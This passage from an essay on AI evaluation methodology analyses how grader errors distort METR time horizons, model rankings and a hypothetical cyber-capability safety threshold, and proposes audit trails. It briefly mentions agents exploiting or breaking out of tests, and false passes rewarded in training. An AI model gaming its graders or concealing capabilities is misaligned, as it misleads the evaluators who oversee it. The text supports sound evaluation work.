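The increase from 28% to 49% is well beyond what chance would explain, although the first step could be chance. The first group also excluded problems on which both attempts passed, so 28% is probably too high for easy problems in general. Only one person checked each answer, and people may disagree about how much a solution can skip. But the judge models' labels also showed the rise with the number of attempts, on separate samples of 1,000 passes per group.

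### How wrong labels move a time horizon

A time horizon depends on a fitted curve, so a few wrong labels can move it a long way. For most tasks, METR takes the human time from the geometric mean of successful human attempts. It then finds the horizon h and steepness β that make the model's pass rates most probable under the curve given earlier. For a task with observed pass rate S and predicted success probability p, the fit adds

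weight × [S × log(p) + (1 − S) × log(1 − p)]

and looks for the values of h and β that make the total as large as possible.

METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its group, which keeps groups of similar tasks from dominating the results. A task in a group of 20 has a weight of 0.22, while a task alone in its group has a weight of 1, so a wrong label on the lone task counts more than four times as much.

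Few tasks determine the curve at long task lengths, and none in the suite that METR analyzed takes longer than 30 hours. Suppose a suite has 100 one-hour tasks, of which a model passes 90, and ten 16-hour tasks, of which it passes four. Because the suite has only two task lengths, the curve fits both pass rates exactly.

| Passes on 1-hour tasks | Passes on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
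| 90 of 100 | 4 of 10 | 10.4 hours |
| 92 of 100 | 4 of 10 | 10.8 hours |
| 90 of 100 | 6 of 10 | 30 hours |

Two false passes on short tasks hardly change the time horizon, but two on long tasks nearly triple it. The fitted success curve then reaches 50% at a task length far beyond any in the suite.

METR's data for Claude Opus 4.6 show how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of research engineering tasks. Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of these, while Opus 4.6 always did. METR believes these passes were legitimate. If they had been false, counting them as failures would probably have lowered the estimate further than leaving out the tasks did. The same sensitivity helps explain why Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 50 minutes when tests graded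 its work and 8 minutes when maintainers did, and why GPT-5.6 Sol's ranged from 11 to over 270 hours depending on how METR counted exploit runs.

Repeated attempts at a long task do little to correct for faults in the task. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third. If a task's tests wrongly pass a model's usual approach, they may pass it in every run.

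METR's confidence intervals don't account for grading errors. METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling groups of tasks, then tasks, then attempts, and refitting the curve each time. This shows how much the result depends on which tasks are in the suite, but an attempt wrongly graded as a pass still counts as a pass whenever it is resampled.

Constant grader error can distort measured time horizons without changing their growth rate. If a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the measured success rate reaches 50% at the task length where the true success rate is one third. For a curve with a steepness of 1, that length is twice the true horizon. If the same error doubles every model's measured horizon, the horizons are all wrong but their doubling time is right. The doubling time can also be wrong if the grader becomes more lenient toward newer models or the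 curves have different slopes.

### A scaling study that checked its grader

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) compared independent attempts with sequential methods, in which a model builds on its earlier answers, and tested whether grading error could have produced the result. Across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, 53.8% of sequential runs got stuck within four steps on a set of answers that they rarely left. Switching at random between several models helped runs escape and raised coverage to 3.3 percentage points above independent attempts.

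One of the benchmarks has 400 olympiad questions. To save money, the researchers graded the answers with a small model, GPT OSS 20B, instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the benchmark's developers had used. The two models agreed on all but 15 of 2,000 randomly chosen answers (99.25%).

That agreement is not high enough by itself to support a coverage result. If the small grader wrongly passed 0.75% of answers, independently of one another, a problem the model never solved would have a 36% chance of being marked correct at least once in 60 attempts. This is the worst case, since some of the disagreements may have been false fails or errors by Gemini.

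Rance and colleagues checked whether the graders' disagreements were linked to a particular method and found no evidence that they were. They then had Gemini regrade the problems whose outcome changed when they mixed models. This turned up 17 disagreements, which did not change the overall figures.

The second check, regrading the problems that decide the comparison, is more valuable because equal error rates per answer can still favor one method. A run that repeats the same wrong answer will usually get the same verdict each time, while a run that tries 60 different answers gives the grader many more chances to make a mistake. Regrading can catch this, but it can't find errors that both graders make or mistakes in the answer key. The graders only had to compare a final answer with the key, so the results also provide little evidence about judges with harder tasks.

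### When a ranking survives

If a grader has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, and its J is positive, a model with a higher true success rate always has a higher expected score. The scores may be far from the true success rates, but the ranking is right, apart from chance variation. The law questions in Fiedler's study, described earlier, came close to this case.

When the error rates differ, the difference between the scores of a weaker model A and a stronger model B is

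score gap = J × true gap + t × difference in sensitivity + (1 − t) × difference in false-pass rate

Suppose model A's true success rate is 40% and model B's is 45%, and the grader's sensitivity minus its false-pass rate is 0.6 for A. If the grader's error rates are the same for both models, B's measured lead is 3 points. If its sensitivity is the same for both but its false-pass rate is about 5.5 points lower for B, that lead disappears. If B's true success rate were 60%, the lead would disappear only if the false-pass rate were 30 points lower for B.

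An audit can rule out a 30-point difference between two models' false-pass rates much more easily than a 5.5-point one. With a false-pass rate of about 30% and 100 audited failures per model, the 95% interval for the difference is about 13 points either way. A mediocre grader can therefore be good enough for a ranking based on a wide gap, but a ranking based on a narrow gap needs a very accurate grader or a very large audit. Model size does not predict the direction of the errors. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B had a larger share of false passes than a specialized mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters.

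A grader can also rank models wrongly when it treats every model alike but is stricter on some subjects. *Checking the Checkers* reports that rule-based graders accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions, a far smaller share than in mathematics. Suppose a benchmark is half mathematics and half science, and the grader accepts 90% of correct answers in mathematics, 50% in science and no wrong answers. A model that is stronger in science can then score below one that is stronger in mathematics, even if it answers more questions correctly overall.

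| | Mathematics | Science | True average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% | 60% | 46% |
| Model B | 50% | 80% | 65% | 42.5% |

Model B is better overall but ranks lower because it does best in the subject where the grader rejects more correct work. Reporting the subjects separately avoids this ranking error.

False passes can also favor a model that is given more attempts than its competitor. Brown and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite problems with five attempts per problem, at less than a third of the cost of a single attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 26.7%. Suppose that about three quarters of the problems were too hard for both models, and that the tests wrongly passed 1% of attempts at those problems, independently of one another. False passes would then add about 3.7 points to DeepSeek's score and 0.7 to Claude's,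 which would account for the whole difference.

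## Choosing between verdicts and verified outcomes

False passes that barely matter in one study can reverse the conclusion of another. Evaluators cannot always avoid this by verifying every attempt, because many tasks have no direct check and others cost too much to check. They therefore have to decide whether a claim needs verified outcomes or whether verdicts are enough, with or without an audit.

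### Five questions to ask before the study

1. Is the claim a ranking ("Model B is better than model A"), a level ("Model B succeeds 70% of the time") or a threshold ("Model B succeeds less than 10% of the time, so it needs no extra safeguards")? A grader that errs equally on every model can still rank them correctly but get every level wrong. For a threshold, errors matter if they could move the result across the line, and near the line a few are enough.

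2. Could true success be as rare as false passes? If so, most passes may be false. An audit that finds no false passes among n truly failed attempts shows, with 95% confidence, only that the false-pass rate is below about 3/n. Getting that limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attempts, so it is usually easier to verify every pass.

3. Could the grader's error rates differ between the systems? Two prompts for the same model usually lead to similar mistakes, but two companies' models may fail in different ways. When in doubt, label attempts by each system.

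4. Did anyone train or select a system using this grader? Suppose a developer makes 50 equally capable versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Its lead comes from luck and false passes. Training on the grader's verdicts has a similar effect, because a false pass earns the same reward as a real success. The evaluator then needs new tasks and a check that played no part in the training.

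5. What would a wrong conclusion cost? A team can undo a change of prompt in minutes, but nobody can recall a model that outsiders have downloaded.

| Result | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Verdicts suffice | The claim is a ranking with a wide gap, success is common, the grader probably errs alike on both systems, nobody trained or selected them with it, and the decision is easy to reverse |
| Verdicts with an audit suffice | The claim is a level, a close ranking, or a threshold that the estimate clears by more than its margin of error, and reviewers can reliably recognize success |
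| Only verified outcomes will do | Success may be as rare as false passes, reviewers are likely to miss the same faults as a grader used in training, or a wrong conclusion would be costly and hard to reverse |

If any condition in the last row holds, that row overrides the other two rows. The evaluator may need to verify only the attempts that could change the conclusion. If no direct check exists, the evaluator can either narrow the claim or report an audited judgment, labeled as a judgment.

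### A comparison of two prompts

Suppose a company's coding agent attempts the same 400 tasks with each of two prompts. With prompt A, 244 attempts pass the tests (61%), and with prompt B, 280 do (70%). Both prompts succeed on 214 tasks, only A succeeds on 30, and only B succeeds on 66. The 95% confidence interval for the 9-point gap is about plus or minus 4.7 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

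If the agent really succeeded 60% of the time with either prompt, and the tests passed the same share of successful attempts with both, grading errors could explain the 9-point gap only if the tests passed 22.5 percentage points more of the failed attempts with B than with A (9/0.4). That is implausible for tests that only run the code, unless prompt B encourages the agent to exploit them. The company can also switch back at any time, so the tests' verdicts are enough for this decision.

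The verdicts wouldn't be enough if the grader were a judge model that reads the agent's closing message and prompt B asked for a confident summary. In Advani's preliminary test, making honest failures sound confident flipped the verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases, about the size of the shift needed here. In that case, the company should remove the closing messages and grade again, or have someone label a sample of attempts from each prompt without knowing which prompt produced them.

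Selection could also inflate the winning prompt's score. If the company had tried 20 equally good prompts, with the same chance variation, the best would score about 3 points above their average by luck. Rerunning the winner and the old prompt on new tasks would remove that advantage. The company would still need an audit before telling customers that its agent succeeds 70% of the time.

### A test for a safety threshold

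Suppose an AI company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can break into a simulated corporate network in at least 10% of attempts. Its new model makes 20 attempts at each of 20 networks. An attempt passes if the model submits a secret code stored on a protected machine. The grader passes 18 of the 400 attempts, or 4.5%.

The dangerous error is to conclude that the model is below the threshold when it is above it, because the company would then release it without the safeguards. False passes make the model look more capable than it is, which can delay a release or lead to unnecessary spending, but reviewers can find them by reading all 18 passes.

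False fails can hide a dangerous ability. The grader might fail an agent that reached the protected machine and copied its files but didn't submit the code, or one that submitted the code with an extra space. If all 18 passes are real and the grader passes 90% of successes, the true success rate is 5%. If it passes only 40% of them, the true rate is about 11%, which is over the threshold.

Ruling this out means checking the 382 fails. If reviewers check 30 at random and find no hidden successes, up to 9.5% of the fails could still be successes, which would put the true rate at nearly 14%. Checking 60 and finding none lowers the upper limit on the true rate to about 9%, which is just under the threshold but leaves almost no room for chance variation between attempts or for successes that reviewers miss.

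The company should therefore verify all 400 outcomes. The simulation can record whether the agent gained access to the protected machine, regardless of what it submitted afterwards. The company should first test this record with scripted break-ins by several routes, because a faulty log would also produce false fails.

Even a perfect log shows only what the model did in this setup. The model may have refused, run out of time or lacked a tool that a real attacker would supply. On CORE-Bench, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 would have scored below a 50% threshold before the changes described earlier and well above it afterwards. The company should count refusals and crashes separately and rerun the crashed attempts. It should also calculate the success rate with exploit runs counted as successes, since an agent that breaks out of the test may have the skill being tested.

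Some thresholds have no single outcome to verify. In a predeployment evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. It was more confident that the model was substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks.

METR (2026) based its judgment of the previous version, Mythos 5.1, mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview, all provided by Anthropic, along with what it knew about earlier models. It also ran a few tests of its own, including one in which the model did open-ended research and wrote a report. Anthropic could review and edit both summaries, and METR approved the final text. This evidence can support an estimate of the model's abilities, but no single result verifies that the model is below the threshold.

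### What different verified outcomes establish

You can check a factorization by multiplying the factors. Finding by hand that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes a while, but checking it takes only a moment. RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of finding the two primes that multiply to give a very large number. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* reports two factoring records from September 2026. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number using the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number using Claude.

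Anyone can confirm that the factors are right by multiplying them. This check doesn't show how much of the achievement belongs to the agents, which adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, or how often an agent would succeed at such a project.

A proof checker confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the definitions and earlier steps. It doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant, so a person has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. In the proof language Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a familiar-looking formula can have an unexpected meaning.

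In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof rests on. Questions of credit matter to anyone who uses the result to measure what the AI contributed, and proof checking can't settle them.

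Laboratory tests can show whether a designed protein attaches to its target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports evidence of binding for all five targets tested, and UA.News puts the share of designs that bound at about 11%. Binding doesn't show that a protein would be a safe or effective medicine. Specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the 11% measures the whole process, not GPT-6 alone. A reader would need results for other design methods on the same targets to judge whether 11% is good.

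A forecast has a verified outcome once the event happens or fails to happen. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.22, where lower is better. It takes about 320 independent questions for the 95% margin of error to shrink to the size of that difference. Forecasts also take time to resolve, so a model tested on next year's events may be out of date by the time the study ends.

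### METR's November 2026 update

Researchers who insist on verified outcomes tend to choose tasks that are easy to check. METR tried to correct for this when it extended its time-horizon suite in November. In January, it had already more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers both automatically scored tasks and tasks that depend on judgment.

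Progress on the automatically scored tasks remained fast. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

In one of the judgment tasks, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of these designs useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Both can be true only if a design can reach the bar without METR's staff considering it useful.

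The update has few judgment tasks, which makes it hard to estimate a trend. The human completion times in the new suite are also mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examines how much errors in such times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

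The claim that horizons double every few months is therefore better supported than the claim that a model can do a week's work. The doubling time could also be biased if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

### Two readings of the gap

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work because researchers choose tasks that software can mark as right or wrong. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimates the time horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The corresponding estimates based on METR's chart are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. Naam also finds that the gap is growing.

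Those longer horizons are estimates based on a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rather than direct measurements by METR. Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete as assigned. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which makes the 80% horizon four times shorter if METR's curve has a steepness of β = 1. If more than 20% are impossible, the model cannot reach 80% at any task length. Impossible tasks could therefore explain part of the gap, although a factor of four would still leave Google's horizon about ten times shorter than the estimate.

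How hard the work is to check doesn't explain the whole gap either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up its research and where they still do poorly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Much of that code should be testable, so the agents probably struggled for other reasons, such as the size of the existing software.

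Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, accepts that models are worse at work that is hard to check, but argues that they are improving quickly at it and are only a couple of years behind. One of Todd's examples is a benchmark that compares models' ratings of more than a thousand conceptual arguments with experts' ratings. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. Another example is a set of realistic legal tasks, of which GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

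Those results are good evidence against the view that progress is limited to mathematics and code. But the argument benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, and the 2028 date comes from extending a trend well beyond the data. Todd also says that conceptual reasoning, research taste and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other abilities. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

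Naam and Todd agree that models currently do worse on messy, judgment-heavy work, but disagree about how fast models are improving at it. METR's few judgment tasks can't settle this. A better test would be to give several generations of models the same judgment tasks and have the same reviewers score the results without knowing which model produced them.

An evaluator who can't wait for such a test should keep the judgment tasks in the study, even with an imperfect grader. Suppose a job consists of 60 tasks that software can check and 40 that need human judgment, and a model succeeds on 90% of the first group and 30% of the second. Its true success rate is 66%. Leaving out the judgment tasks gives 90%, which is 24 points too high. Including them, with a grader that has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, gives about 73%, which is 7 points too high. An audit could reduce that error further,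 but more checking of the other 60 tasks wouldn't show how the model does on the 40 omitted ones.

### Audit trails and what they cost

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests impose, what the benchmark's makers did about leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, that part would also get its own published score. The rule would cover companies' private benchmarks too.

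OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not describe the tasks or say how it had vetted them. An outsider can't tell whether the 4.6-point gain reflects better work, a difference in grading errors, or the choice of a model version that did well on that benchmark.

Ganhotra also points out that OpenAI published its findings on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro without the label for each task. With the labels for SWE-Bench Pro, other researchers could have compared OpenAI's list of broken tasks with their own and learned why its two reviews differed by 49 tasks.

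The main requirement is reviewers' time. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, for a total of 1,430 reviews. If each review took half an hour, a figure assumed here for illustration, they would take 715 hours. But the benchmark's makers need to do this only once per version, and everyone who uses the benchmark benefits. Auditing the grader's errors is a smaller job, but it has to be repeated for each new model. Labeling 200 attempts at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours.

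Publishing the full grading record can damage a benchmark. A list of hidden requirements helps users interpret a score, but it also gives developers the details they need to pass. This does serious harm to a private test, though little to a benchmark whose answers are already public. The makers of a private test could give the full record to an independent auditor and publish only the totals.

Companies may also object to revealing confidential information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning, but they know where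 it depends on hidden evidence. Naam considers the redactions irresponsible because the public has so much at stake.

The audit trail is worth the effort for a public leaderboard that many companies use to choose products. For a reversible choice between two prompts, it would take more work than undoing a mistake, so a note of the claim, the grader and the raw results is enough. The template below is for studies between these extremes and for safety decisions. It supplements the error rates and intervals that any corrected score should include. The example continues the invented threshold test, in which the original grader missed four successes that were visible in the access log.

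| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and its type | The model breaks into the simulated networks in under 10% of attempts (threshold) |
| Definition of success | The agent gains access to the protected machine by any route |
| Tasks | 20 networks, 20 attempts each |
| Relevant work left out | Attacks that depend on deceiving employees, which the simulation can't represent |
| Grader | Exact match with the secret code, version 1.2 |
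| Verified outcomes | Access log for all 400 attempts; the log also recorded all 12 scripted break-ins |
| Grader's errors | 4 false fails and no false passes |
| Result | Raw pass rate 4.5%; verified success rate 5.5% (22 of 400) |
| Exploit runs and refusals | 1 exploit run and 3 refusals, all counted as failures; 6.5% if all four count as successes |
| Training and selection | The company did not train on these networks or use this score to choose a model version |
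| Information withheld | Network designs and transcripts, which an outside auditor has read |
| Limits of the conclusion | Applies to this agent setup; retest if the model gets better tools |
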